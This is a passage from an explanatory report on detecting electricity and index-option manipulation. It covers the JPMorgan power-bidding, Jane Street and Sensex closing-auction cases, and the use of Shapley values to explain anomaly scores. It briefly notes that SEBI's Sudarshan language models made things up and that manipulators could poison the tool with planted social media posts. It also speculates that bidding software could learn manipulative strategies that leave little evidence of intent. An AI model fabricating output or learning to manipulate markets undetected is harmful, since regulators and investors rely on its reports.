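|---|---|
| Offered −$30 for the last hours of one day, then asked for $999 for the first two hours of the next | The auction planned one day at a time, and the plant could not shut down instantly |
| Sold standby services for $1, then asked for $999 for the energy the plant had to produce to provide them | Staff had to order the plant to a higher output by hand |
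| Won the last four hours of a Sunday with a low offer, then raised the plant's minimum running time from 4 hours to 20 and most of Monday's prices to $1,000 | The Midwest operator's software would have kept the plant on for another 16 hours, but a person intervened |

The first strategy shows the weakness of an impact test that measures only the market price. The market price was about $12 between midnight and 2 a.m. while JPMorgan received $999, because the extra money came from outside the auction. The Midwest operator's current test is better because it also checks whether an offer increased certain make-whole payments, according to FERC (2020). New England's 10% limit for plants that run on manual orders would block the second strategy, and its tariff also limits how much an owner can lengthen a plant's minimum running time.

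Each of these fixes addresses a known trick. A more general check would compare the make-whole payment with the loss it is supposed to cover. On September 22, the payment was 4.6 times the plant's loss at market prices. From September 2010 to March 2011, two of the plants lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments, again about 4.6 times as much. An analyst could have spotted this without understanding the payment formula, but would have needed the plants' real costs. Known costs were as useful against JPMorgan as they are against a $160 offer, provided the operator used them to check the payments.

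#### What JPMorgan told the market monitor

California's operator noticed the bidding in January 2011, according to Electricity Forum's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers*. In March and April, its market monitor asked JPMorgan to explain it. The traders replied that they wanted the operator to select their plants and to respond to the real-time market, but they did not mention make-whole payments.

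JPMorgan's own documents were more informative. In a January 2011 presentation, the company reported that it had "successfully executed a new asset optimization strategy" and gave the make-whole revenue it had captured. The market monitor also asked for the spreadsheets the company used to judge whether the plants were profitable. The monitor first received accounting reports that the traders did not use, and got the traders' daily estimates only in October. California's operator fined the company $486,000 for the delay.

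The operators asked FERC for five urgent rule changes in 2011 and 2012, before they had a full explanation, and FERC approved all of them. JPMorgan settled in July 2013, almost three years after the first strategy began. It agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that it had broken the rules.

People designed these bids, which exploited the operators' software. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that JPMorgan had learned to predict the auction's response by testing its strategies and reviewing the results. Bidding software could learn in the same way, but it would not write a presentation describing its strategy, so a regulator would have much less evidence of intent.

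### EU rules on algorithmic energy trading

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1227/2011* (2011), known as REMIT, bans market manipulation, which includes fixing a price at an artificial level, but sets no numerical limit on offers. A trader can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice, so EU law relies more on the trader's own explanation than New England's test does.

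An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024), added rules for algorithmic trading. The definition covers any trading in which a computer algorithm decides such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. It leaves out software that only routes orders. Firms that trade this way must:

- test and monitor their systems, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders;
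- notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU agency that coordinates energy regulators;
- describe their strategies, trading limits, controls and tests if the national regulator asks;
- keep records of all this for five years.

The law firm Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?* notes that the new rules follow the model of MiFID II. They share MiFID II's main weakness, which is that a description of a strategy doesn't explain why the software made a particular bid.

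Many firms that use algorithmic trading do not seem to have declared it. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) reports that only 671 of 21,169 registered market participants had done so. These figures slightly understate compliance, because only 2,812 participants were active on organised markets in the first quarter of 2026. But automated systems accounted for 70% of the volume on EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, in 2024, up from 44% in 2020. ACER considers the number of declarations too low. From October 29, 2027, it will receive a code identifying the algorithm behind each reported transaction, which should make undeclared algorithms easier to find.

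#### Bots that jammed a Spanish exchange

Comparing offers with costs would not have caught the best-known recent case of automated manipulation in European electricity. In 2024, the Spanish regulator CNMC penalised three companies for using bots on the country's continuous intraday market, where traders buy and sell through an order book until shortly before delivery. According to the regulator, the bots sent large numbers of orders, most of which did not meet the exchange's basic requirements, to overload the computer that queued orders.

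At the time, the exchange processed orders on a first come, first served basis. The companies wanted their genuine sell orders at the front of the queue when new capacity on the power lines to France became available, so that they could trade with the highest bidders there. The regulator's decisions were open to appeal.

The evidence was in the number and timing of these orders and in the exchange's rejection of them, while their prices could be normal. An investigator with a record of only valid orders would have missed most of it. In March 2023, the exchange began to rank orders by price, which removed the reward for jamming the queue. As with the JPMorgan rule changes, this was probably more effective than a better detector would have been.

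#### More automated surveillance

ACER collects over 80 million transaction records a day, including orders, and its systems generate alerts from some of them. In the year to March 2026, it notified national regulators of 25 instances of suspicious behaviour. It also tracks the number of order events (submissions, changes and cancellations) per trade, which has grown steadily in intraday electricity markets since 2016. A high ratio can be a sign of bots flooding an exchange with order events, but legitimate algorithms can also raise it.

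The EU agency, ACER, is gaining powers as well as data. National regulators conduct most investigations, but Agence Europe's *ACER unveils how it will conduct cross-border investigations* (2026) reported that ACER would begin its own cross-border investigations in the second half of 2026. In August, ACER (2026) announced that it was adapting its surveillance to algorithmic trading.

The industry broadly expects machine learning to play a part. At a workshop in June, 73% of 70 voters agreed that algorithmic trading required more automated surveillance, including AI, according to ACER's *Main takeaways* (2026). This poll of attendees is not evidence that AI finds more manipulation.

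Machine learning seems most useful for detecting what a cost threshold ignores. A model trained on past bids might flag a plant that alternates between −$30 and $999, or whose minimum running time suddenly changes from 4 hours to 20. It would be less likely to flag a strategy that a company had used every day for months, because it could learn that strategy as normal. Its alerts would also need more explanation than a comparison with a $40 reference. An operator could use such a model to choose which bids to examine, then rerun the auction and recalculate the make-whole payments without them. The plant's owner could then dispute the recalculation, whatever had prompted it.

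## Two manipulation cases in Indian index options

A regulator can check the price of a power station's output against its production cost, but a share index has no production cost. An option on an index, however, pays out by a fixed formula, so a regulator that knows where the index would have finished without a trader's orders can calculate what those orders earned on the trader's options. It is difficult to work out where the index would have finished.

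India's securities regulator, SEBI, has attempted this in two recent cases. In July 2025, it accused Jane Street, a US trading firm, of manipulating an index of Indian bank shares. In August 2026, it accused a JPMorgan unit in Mauritius and a Mumbai broker of manipulating the Sensex, an index of 30 large companies, during a ten-minute auction. SEBI made both accusations in interim orders, before the firms had answered the charges, so its findings are preliminary.

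### How a small market sets prices in a large one

A call option on an index pays its holder one rupee for every point the index finishes above a stated level, the strike price. A put option pays one rupee for every point the index finishes below the strike price. The buyer pays up front, and the seller keeps that money whatever happens. Options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, expired every week during most of the period SEBI examined. On expiry day, a modest move in the index can make a nearly worthless option valuable.

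SEBI compares options with shares by converting the options to a "cash-equivalent" amount, the value of shares that would gain or lose as much from a small move in the index. According to SEBI's order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), trading in Bank Nifty options on January 17, 2024 was 353 times as large by this measure as trading in the 12 shares. About 1.6 million participants traded the options that day, but only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares.

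The share prices determine the index, which determines what the options pay. A trader with enough money could therefore push prices in the smaller share market, lose a little there and make much more in the larger options market.

### From a lawsuit to 18 trading days

SEBI began looking at Jane Street after the press reported in April 2024 on a lawsuit in which the firm accused others of using its secret trading strategies. A court hearing revealed that the strategies concerned Indian options. SEBI asked the National Stock Exchange (NSE) to examine the firm's trades in July 2024 and set up its own team that December. It published its order in July 2025, almost 18 months after the day it analysed most closely.

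SEBI started with 27 months of trading, from January 2023 to March 2025. Jane Street had made ₹43,289 crore on index options in that time and lost ₹7,687 crore on shares and futures. (A crore is 10 million rupees, worth about $120,000 in early 2024.) Bank Nifty options accounted for ₹17,319 crore of the profit. SEBI then narrowed the period down:

1. It ranked the days by the firm's profit on Bank Nifty options and kept the top 30.
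2. It kept the 19 of these that were expiry days.
3. It reviewed those days minute by minute and kept 17.
4. It added one day from its preliminary review, for a total of 18.

SEBI alleged that on 15 of the 18 days, the firm traded heavily in bank shares and futures in one direction and later reversed those trades. On the other three days, SEBI alleged, the firm traded heavily towards the close.

SEBI stressed that it used profit only to choose which days to examine, not as evidence of wrongdoing. But this choice limits what the 18 days can prove. A firm's most profitable days tend to be days when the index moved in its favour, so the favourable moves are not evidence of wrongdoing. SEBI also found that the firm traded four to five times as much in the bank shares and related futures on January 17 as on the days before and after, but neither of those days was a Bank Nifty expiry. A better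 comparison would be with expiry days on which the firm earned little or lost money, to see whether it traded in the same way.

### January 17, 2024

Bank Nifty opened more than 3% down that morning, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Jane Street then traded as follows:

| | Bank shares and futures | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15–11:47 a.m. | Bought ₹4,370 crore | Added bearish positions equivalent to ₹32,115 crore |
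| 11:49 a.m.–3:30 p.m. | Sold ₹5,372 crore | Closed some positions and let others expire |
| Result for the day | Lost ₹61.6 crore | Gained ₹734.9 crore |

The bearish positions came from buying puts and selling calls, and were 7.3 times as large as the morning's purchases. If the index fell 1%, the firm would lose about ₹44 crore on the shares and futures it had bought and gain roughly ₹321 crore on the options. (The second figure is approximate because an option's sensitivity changes as the index moves.)

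SEBI alleges that the firm's morning purchases held the index up, so other traders overpaid for calls and sold puts too cheaply. It also alleges that the firm's afternoon sales pushed the index down and made the firm's options more valuable. A put with a strike price of 47,000 cost ₹144.90 at the end of the first minute of trading and ₹935.80 just before the close.

Because the pattern repeated over 15 days, SEBI also concluded that the firm and its trading systems were designed to reverse the morning's trades.

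### Testing SEBI's attribution of price changes

SEBI tried to measure how much Jane Street had moved each share. For each of the firm's trades, it subtracted the price of the previous trade in the same share, whoever had made it. It then added up the differences. If *p*ₖ is the price of trade *k*, the firm's contribution is

*A* = Σ (*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₋₁), summed over the firm's own trades

The same sum over everyone's trades equals the total price change, so SEBI subtracted the firm's contribution from that change and attributed the rest to all other traders.

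ICICI Bank's shares fell ₹6.45 during the morning period, from ₹994.20 to ₹987.75. Jane Street made 34,673 purchases of the shares, of which 7,512 were above the previous price, 1,705 were below it, and the rest were at the same price. The differences between its purchase prices and the previous prices added up to +₹1,652.85, so SEBI attributed −₹1,659.30 (−6.45 − 1,652.85) to everyone else.

Neither number can be a real effect on the price, because a morning's buying did not add ₹1,653 to a share priced at ₹994. For the index, SEBI calculated a morning contribution of +49,047.61 points, which was more than the index's entire value. Its afternoon figure, −55,713.56 points, would have taken the index below zero.

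The totals get so large because of the gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose buyers are bidding ₹99.95 for a share and sellers are asking ₹100.05. One trader buys at ₹100.05, another sells at ₹99.95, and they keep alternating. Each purchase scores +0.10 and each sale −0.10. After 1,000 rounds, the buyer's total is about +100 and the seller's about −100, although the price has not moved overall. SEBI's measure mostly counts how often a trader accepted the other side's price. Unlike a Shapley value, it also depends on the order in which the trades occurred.

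If the measure captured the firm's influence, ICICI Bank's price should have risen most when the firm's score was highest. SEBI's minute-by-minute figures for the first eight minutes allow a simple check of this. The price change below is the sum of the two scores.

| Minute starting | Jane Street's score | Everyone else's score | Change in ICICI Bank's price (₹) | Change in Bank Nifty (points) |
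|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | +2.25 | +7.85 | +10.10 | +240 |
| 9:16 | +35.85 | −31.95 | +3.90 | +65 |
| 9:17 | +24.75 | −25.20 | −0.45 | +135 |
| 9:18 | +2.20 | −3.65 | −1.45 | +46 |
| 9:19 | +0.75 | +2.80 | +3.55 | +46 |
| 9:20 | −1.05 | +2.20 | +1.15 | +37 |
| 9:21 | +8.05 | −8.65 | −0.60 | +25 |
| 9:22 | +29.25 | −31.50 | −2.25 | +8 |

In the four minutes when Jane Street scored highest, its scores added up to 97.90 and the share rose by ₹0.60. In the other four minutes, its scores added up to 4.15 and the share rose by ₹13.35.

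This doesn't clear the firm, because its purchases may have stopped the price from falling, and the table leaves out its purchases of futures, which would also have affected the shares. The firm's share of the buying is better evidence that it influenced prices. It was by far the largest net buyer of the bank shares that morning, and made roughly 15–25% of all purchases in each stock it bought except HDFC Bank. A buyer that large very probably raised prices somewhat. To estimate by how much, SEBI could have measured how far these shares usually move after a purchase of a given size, and applied the result to the firm's purchases on January 17.

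### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street told SEBI in August 2024 that trades like these were meant to "remove unwanted delta", that is, to reduce its exposure to movements in the index. SEBI called such statements "bland". The firm has since described its trading as ordinary index arbitrage (Tiwari, 2025, *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'*).

Index arbitrage relies on a link between call and put prices. If someone buys a call and sells a put with the same strike price, they gain or lose one rupee for each point the index moves, just as if they owned the index. On expiry day, the strike price plus the call's price minus the put's price should therefore be close to the index. If the result is higher than the index, an arbitrageur can sell calls, buy puts and buy the shares in the index, and keep the difference.

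SEBI's price table offers some support for this defence. At the end of the first minute, the 47,000 call cost ₹479.90 and the put ₹144.90, which implies an index of 47,335, 521 points above the actual index of 46,814. Over the next seven minutes the gap shrank to about 10 points, as the index rose and the call fell to ₹308.05. Other traders were paying the highest prices for calls before the firm had made most of its share purchases, which began 43 seconds after the market opened, though it had been buying futures since the fifth second. So options traders seem to have already expected the shares to recover, and an arbitrageur would have bought shares and sold calls, as the firm did.

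The afternoon reversal also fits arbitrage. Once the options expire, the arbitrageur no longer needs the shares and sells them. The loss of ₹61.6 crore is also weak evidence of manipulation. SEBI argued that the share and futures trades made no economic sense on their own, but this is true of many hedges, where one side is expected to lose when the other gains.

Arbitrage doesn't explain the size of the options positions. An arbitrageur would have matched ₹4,370 crore of shares and futures with about ₹4,370 crore of options. Jane Street added over seven times that much, so some ₹27,700 crore was a bet that the index would fall, unless the firm had offsetting positions elsewhere. A large bearish bet is legal, but it becomes manipulation if the trader buys shares to get a better price for the bet or sells them to make it pay off. The ratio of 7.3 shows that the firm had a strong motive to do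 this, but it doesn't prove that the firm traded shares for that purpose.

### Trading towards the close

The three other days involved a simpler alleged method, known as "marking the close". On July 10, 2024, Jane Street sold about ₹2,800 crore of bank shares and futures in the last hour, and by the close it held bearish options equivalent to ₹44,154 crore. The options' payout depended on the average prices of the bank shares over the last half hour, so the firm could have profited by pushing those prices down, without misleading any options traders.

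SEBI described a sharp fall in the index towards the end of that day, but its own table shows Bank Nifty futures at 52,282.95 when the firm began selling them and slightly higher, at 52,311.50, when it finished. Only ₹163 crore of the sales were of shares and the rest were of futures, so most of any effect on the options would have been indirect. The index might still have finished higher without the firm's sales, but SEBI would need to estimate how much higher.

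On SEBI's instructions, the NSE warned Jane Street in February 2025 to stop taking such large positions and trading in this way. SEBI alleged that the firm marked the close again on three days that May, this time by buying, and made ₹370 crore on options. Ignoring a warning would be evidence of intent if the trading was manipulative, but SEBI's price measure does little to show whether it was. On May 15, the firm spent more on Reliance futures than on any other company's futures. SEBI's measure attributes +2.90 to the firm's trades in them and +15.40 to everyone else's.

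### The fight over documents

SEBI temporarily barred Jane Street from trading and ordered it to hand over ₹4,843 crore in alleged unlawful gains. SEBI lifted the ban once the firm deposited the money. The firm appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025, mainly to obtain documents. Tiwari reports that the firm told the tribunal that SEBI's surveillance department had reviewed its trading and, in over 90% of the periods examined, could not establish that the firm had moved prices in its favour. The NSE's review had reportedly also found no proof.

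According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, the firm said these reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months. Its lawyer asked why SEBI had started again in December 2024, and pointed to a complaint from a UAE hedge fund. The reviews, as the firm describes them, weaken SEBI's case but don't directly contradict it. Even if the firm had no provable influence in 90% of the periods, it could have manipulated the index in some of the rest, and SEBI's order focuses on a few selected days.

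The firm also wants order logs with counterparties, times, prices and quantities. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* reports that SEBI's lawyers called counterparties irrelevant because nobody had alleged collusion, and said SEBI only had to share what it had relied on. SEBI has a point about the counterparties' names, but the firm would need the times and prices of other traders' orders to check what SEBI attributed to "everyone else". On October 21, 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. That decision will not settle whether the firm manipulated the index.

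### The closing auction of August 13, 2026

On August 3, 2026, SEBI introduced an auction to set closing prices, initially for shares that have options or futures. Ordinary trading in these shares stops at 3:15 p.m., and the exchange calculates a reference price for each. From 3:20 until a random moment between 3:28 and 3:30, traders can enter, change and cancel orders within 3% of that price. The exchange then chooses the single price at which the most shares can trade. During the auction, the exchange publishes "indicative" prices based on the orders so far, and an indicative value for the index.

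Sensex options expired on August 13, so the auction at the BSE, one of India's two main stock exchanges, would determine their payouts. SEBI's order, in the Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS* (2026), identifies the JPMorgan unit as Copthall Mauritius Investment and the Mumbai broker as Mansi Share and Stock Broking.

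| Time (p.m.) | Orders | Indicative Sensex |
|---|---|---|
| 3:20:41–3:20:43 | Copthall enters buy orders worth ₹66.6 crore across all 30 companies, almost 3% above the reference prices | Rises 362 points, to 78,023 |
| 3:21:03–3:24:59 | Mansi enters sell orders in eight companies, over half of them by quantity about 2.5% or more below the reference prices | Falls to 77,708 by 3:24:07 |
| 3:24:08–3:24:20 | Copthall enters another ₹126.6 crore of buy orders | Rises 133 points |
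| 3:26:02–3:26:05 | Mansi cancels its sell orders | Jumps 233 points |
| 3:26:14 | Copthall enters another ₹98.1 crore of buy orders | Rises 66 points |
| 3:26:21 | Copthall cancels its latest orders | |

The Sensex closed at 78,080. Its reference value before the auction had been 77,830.

#### Copthall's buy orders

Copthall accounted for 86.6% of completed purchases over the whole auction. This is a better measure of its dominance than its 99.91% share of the value of limit buy orders entered in the first two seconds of its buying, because the other 54 orders in those two seconds were worth only about $6,000 altogether. Tejas Shah of the broker Equirus Securities blamed the episode on a lack of liquidity at the BSE, according to NDTV's *Market Regulator Bans JPMorgan Unit From Trading Over Sensex Price Rigging*.

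Copthall stood to gain from a higher close because it had bought calls and sold the same number of puts at each of three strike prices, 123,400 pairs in all. Each pair gained one rupee for every point the index rose. SEBI estimated that the Sensex would otherwise have closed at about 77,840, assuming it would have fallen 0.16%, as the NSE's main index did that day. On this estimate, Copthall gained ₹29.6 million (240 points × 123,400 pairs), or about $311,000.

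The estimate is plausible, since it is close to the reference value of 77,830. But SEBI could have done better by rerunning the auction without Copthall's orders, much as a grid operator reruns its auction to test a suspicious offer. This would have been a useful check, even though other traders can see the indicative prices and might have placed different orders without Copthall's.

SEBI saw no economic reason for a buyer to offer 3% above the reference price. This argument is weak because everyone in the auction trades at the same price. A buyer who offers ₹103 for a share pays only ₹99 if that is the auction price, so a high offer may just be a way to make sure of buying.

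An investor may also want to buy shares at the close to replace options that are about to expire. Copthall's options were equivalent to about ₹960 crore of shares. It bought ₹1,251 crore of shares on the two main exchanges that day, but only ₹191 crore of them in the BSE's closing auction. A 1% higher closing price would therefore have cost Copthall about ₹1.9 crore more for the auction shares and earned it about ₹9.6 crore on its options. Copthall would also need to explain why it cancelled ₹98 crore of orders seven seconds after entering them.

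Business Today's *CAS case* reports that JPMorgan's clients invest in India through Copthall. In its order, SEBI treats the options and the share orders as belonging to one trader. If one client held the options and another ordered the shares, the alleged motive would largely disappear, so investigators need to find out whose orders these were.

#### Mansi's sell orders

Mansi held puts, which became more valuable as the indicative index fell. It sold the puts it had held at 3:20 while its sell orders in the auction were holding the index down, then cancelled its orders for 99.06% of the shares it had offered. This resembles the spoofing to which Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty. The index jumped 233 points within seconds of the cancellations, which is strong evidence of the orders' effect, so SEBI did not have to compare Mansi's scores with everyone else's.

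SEBI's estimate of Mansi's profit is harder to defend. SEBI counted everything Mansi received for those puts, ₹7.16 million, as wrongful gain, because the puts would have been worthless at the actual close of 78,080. But SEBI also alleged that Copthall had inflated that close from a fair level of 77,840. At that level, the same puts would have paid ₹9.65 million, so Mansi would have made more by keeping them. SEBI used the fair level to calculate Copthall's gain but not Mansi's. Mansi's cancelled orders might still break the rules, which prohibit transactions that a trader doesn't intend to carry out.

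SEBI did not allege that the two firms had worked together, and their options positions gave them opposite interests.

#### The order and the lifting of the ban

On August 19, six days after the auction, SEBI ordered the firms to deposit their alleged gains and barred them from the market until they did. The JPMorgan unit was likely to argue that any breach was technical and was expected to ask SEBI for clarification before considering an appeal, according to Business Standard's *JPMorgan India unit to argue that any regulatory breach was technical* (2026).

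Both firms deposited the money, and SEBI lifted the trading ban, as Business Standard's *India lifts ban on JPMorgan Chase & Co unit in index manipulation* reported on September 9, citing unnamed people. Under the order, the deposit does not end a separate ban on taking part in closing auctions. SEBI was still investigating and planned to issue another order after hearing from both firms.

### What the AI alert contributed

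In the order, SEBI explained that its surveillance staff had monitored the new auction every day since its launch and had noticed abnormal spikes in the indicative Sensex. SEBI did not mention AI there, but the journalists Chakraborty and Bhatia reported in September 2026 that an alert from AI and machine-learning tools was among the factors behind the case. They also reported, citing an unnamed person, that SEBI acted six days after its surveillance systems flagged the trading.

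Both accounts can be true, but the AI may not have made much difference. A fixed rule or a person looking at the published chart could have caught a two-second jump of 362 points. The new auction probably helped more, because it confined the suspicious orders to ten minutes and showed their effect on the index as it happened.

AI could be more useful for matching many kinds of data. According to Chakraborty and Bhatia, SEBI's analysts use it to search share volumes, derivatives positions and algorithm identifiers for anomalies. They also compare promotional posts on social media with trading records to find pump-and-dump schemes. SEBI introduced Sudarshan, an in-house AI tool, in 2021, and its team of engineers and analysts has grown from about 20 people to over 200 in five years.

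The language models in early versions of Sudarshan made things up, and SEBI has had trouble obtaining enough processors. Sudarshan's use of social media also exposes it to data poisoning, in which someone plants false material to change how a model behaves. Manipulators could, for example, use bots to make an honest company's shares look like the target of a pump-and-dump scheme. SEBI requires officials to review its systems' output and make sure that any decision could withstand a legal challenge.

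### From an alert to proof

SEBI could use an alert about the spikes to decide which minutes to examine. To prove manipulation, it must also show that the firm's orders moved the price, that the firm profited or stood to profit, and that the firm had no honest reason for trading as it did. The evidence is stronger for some of these points than for others.

The evidence that Mansi moved the index is the easiest to check, because anyone with the order log can see which orders Mansi cancelled and how the index then moved, without a statistical model. Mansi's options sales provide a motive, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for withdrawing nearly all of its sell orders just after selling its puts.

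The order log clearly shows what Copthall ordered, and the gain is simple to calculate if one accepts the estimated fair close. SEBI's case is weaker on intent, because Copthall bought most, by value, of the shares it ordered in its first two rounds, and may have been acting for clients who wanted them.

The Jane Street case depends more on interpretation. Trading was continuous, so SEBI couldn't rerun the market without the firm's orders, and its measure of price impact is a poor substitute. The most persuasive evidence is the size and timing of the firm's positions, which others can check against trading records and the firm can try to explain. SEBI should rely on that evidence and drop the claim that the firm added 49,000 points to an index of about 47,000.

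## Explaining anomaly scores with Shapley values

Most alerts are less obvious than a two-second jump in the Sensex, and an analyst can't tell from an anomaly score alone where to start looking. A common solution is to calculate the score with an isolation forest and then use Shapley values to divide it among the detector's inputs.

Using Shapley values to explain anomaly scores is attractive because it requires no confirmed cases of misconduct. The calculation is sound, but the result can mislead an analyst about what was suspicious.

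### How an isolation forest scores an account

Suppose an isolation forest uses random splits to score accounts on three inputs, which are the cancellation rate, the average order size and the usual time of trading. *RIFT* (2026) sets out how to build a single tree:

1. Draw a random sample of accounts. The method's inventors used 256, according to *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020).
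2. Choose one input at random, then a random value between the lowest and highest in the group.
3. Split the group at that value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each new group until every account is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.

An account's path length is the number of splits it takes to isolate it, and unusual accounts tend to have short path lengths. If 255 accounts cancel between 20% and 60% of their orders and one cancels 98%, a first split on cancellation rate has a 49% chance of landing in the empty range between 60% and 98%, which would isolate that one account immediately. An account in the middle of the group has close neighbours on both sides, so isolating it usually takes many more splits.

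This is one possible path for the account that cancels 98%:

| Split | Accounts left in its group |
|---|---|
| None yet | 256 |
| Average order above 4,000 shares | 61 |
| Cancellation rate above 55% | 9 |
| Trades mostly after 2:10 p.m. | 4 |
| Cancellation rate above 71% | 1 |

The path length here is four. Another tree might isolate the same account after one split or seven, so the forest averages over many trees, typically 100. It then converts the average path length, E[*h*], into a score:

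*s* = 2^(−E[*h*]/*c*(*n*))

Here *c*(*n*) is the average path length to expect in a sample of *n* accounts. *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) gives the formula:

*c*(*n*) = 2(ln(*n* − 1) + 0.5772) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 256, this comes to 10.24. An account with an average path length of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.24) = 0.76. One that takes 10.24 splits scores exactly 0.50, and one that takes 14 scores 0.39. (Trees usually stop after about eight splits in a sample of this size. If several accounts are still together at that point, the software adds an estimate of the splits they would have needed.)

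Scores close to 1 suggest an anomaly. *Isolation Mondrian Forest* mentions 0.5 as a possible threshold, but this would flag every account that is easier to isolate than the formula's average, probably far too many for a regulator.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Suppose the account's average path length over all the trees is 4.25, which gives a score of 0.75. The analyst wants to know how much of this score comes from the account's cancellation rate (A), order size (B) and time of trading (C).

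To calculate Shapley values, the software needs to know what the score would be if it knew only some of the inputs. A forest can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills each gap with values from other accounts, scores the resulting hybrids and takes the average. Suppose it gets these results:

| Inputs taken from the account itself | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| A | 0.50 |
| B | 0.45 |
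| C | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.75 |
| A and C | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.45 |
| A, B and C | 0.75 |

Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, write the Shapley value of input *i* as

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*N* is the number of inputs and *v* is the score. The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the score when the software already knows the inputs in *S*. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. With three inputs, there are only six orders, so one can list them:

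| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.20** | **0.15** | **0** |

The averages add up to 0.35, the difference between the account's score and the starting score of 0.40. They also don't depend on which input comes first, whereas SEBI's price attribution depended on the sequence of trades.

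The cancellation rate alone added 0.10 to the anomaly score and the order size alone added 0.05, but together they added 0.35. The Shapley formula split the extra 0.20 equally between them, giving the cancellation rate a value of 0.20 and the order size 0.15. From these values, an analyst would probably conclude that the cancellation rate was the main problem and the order size a second, slightly smaller one, even though most of the increase came from the combination.

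A very different detector, which always adds 0.20 for heavy cancelling and 0.15 for large orders, would give the same three Shapley values. An analyst using that detector should be wary of any account that cancels heavily. But under the real detector, an account that cancels many small orders scores only 0.50 and may well be an ordinary market maker. Nearly always cancelling large orders looks much more like spoofing.

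The software could report the effect of the combination separately, as 0.75 − 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.20. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs, so it would have to show only the few with the largest effects.

### Which accounts to compare with

The Shapley values also depend on whose data replace the features left out of each calculation. *The Explanation Game* (2019) says that they explain a result in contrast to a reference group. The table shows the same account's Shapley values for three different reference groups. For simplicity, all members of a group trade alike.

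| Comparison group | Starting score | Cancellation rate | Order size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical investors (few cancellations, small orders) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Market makers (many cancellations, small orders) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Pension funds (few cancellations, large orders) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |

The account scores 0.75 in every row. The three explanations differ because each compares the account with a different group, and all three are correct. A regulator who suspects a market maker of spoofing should compare it with other market makers, which would draw attention to its order size. The same input can raise the score relative to one group and lower it relative to another.

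*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the comparison group to suit the question. It criticises the habit of comparing a case with every case that got the opposite result, since many of those may have nothing in common with it. Comparing it with the average of all cases is no safer. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no real case with the average result. If half the accounts in a market score 0.35 and half score 0.50, the average is 0.425, which no account scores.

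A single reference account is easier to understand, but someone has to pick it. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single reference only when an informative one exists. In market surveillance, the scored account's own trading in the previous month would often be a good choice.

*On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) avoids the choice by filling each gap with whatever value makes the score lowest, which compares the account with the most ordinary-looking version of itself. This suits anomaly scores well, since an analyst usually wants to know why the account looks unusual. However, the most ordinary-looking version may be one that no trader would produce.

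### Inputs that normally move together

Busy accounts send many orders and cancel many, so the two counts are correlated. Filling in one count without regard to the other can create impossible accounts, such as one that sent 10 orders and cancelled 500. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* finds that accounting for strong correlations changes the Shapley values greatly. However, the new values can mislead in a different way.

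Blum and colleagues studied sensors instead of traders, using a detector whose score rises as a set of readings becomes less probable. They proved that when the sensors are unrelated, Shapley values are no better at finding the faulty one than checking how improbable each reading is by itself. That check needs one calculation per sensor, whereas the number of calculations for Shapley values doubles with each extra sensor.

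They then simulated two correlated sensors, of which only the second was faulty. In some cases, as the fault grew, the probability that the Shapley test wrongly implicated the first sensor approached one. A short calculation shows why. Let the first reading be exactly average and the second *m* standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of ρ between them. Ignoring constants, the Shapley value of the healthy sensor is

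φ₁ = ρ²*m*² / [4(1 − ρ²)]

When one of two correlated sensors is faulty, the healthy one can also receive a large Shapley value. If one reading is extreme, the other usually is too, so the detector scores an average reading as anomalous. The healthy sensor's share of the total score is ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation between the sensors, or about 40% when ρ is 0.9. Its Shapley value grows with the square of the fault's size, so it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

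This makes some sense, because the pair is strange. When an account has an extreme number of cancellations and an average number of orders, the analyst should look at both counts. But an analyst who has to decide which of two records is corrupt could easily pick the wrong one. Takeishi and Kawahara note that locating the source of an anomaly rigorously requires a causal model of the system, which a surveillance detector doesn't have.

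### Other ways to explain an alert

The main alternatives to Shapley values are local surrogate models (such as LIME), counterfactuals, similar past cases, and detectors built to be interpretable. The table compares them by fidelity (how closely they match what the detector did), stability (whether they give the same answer each time), speed, and usefulness to an analyst.

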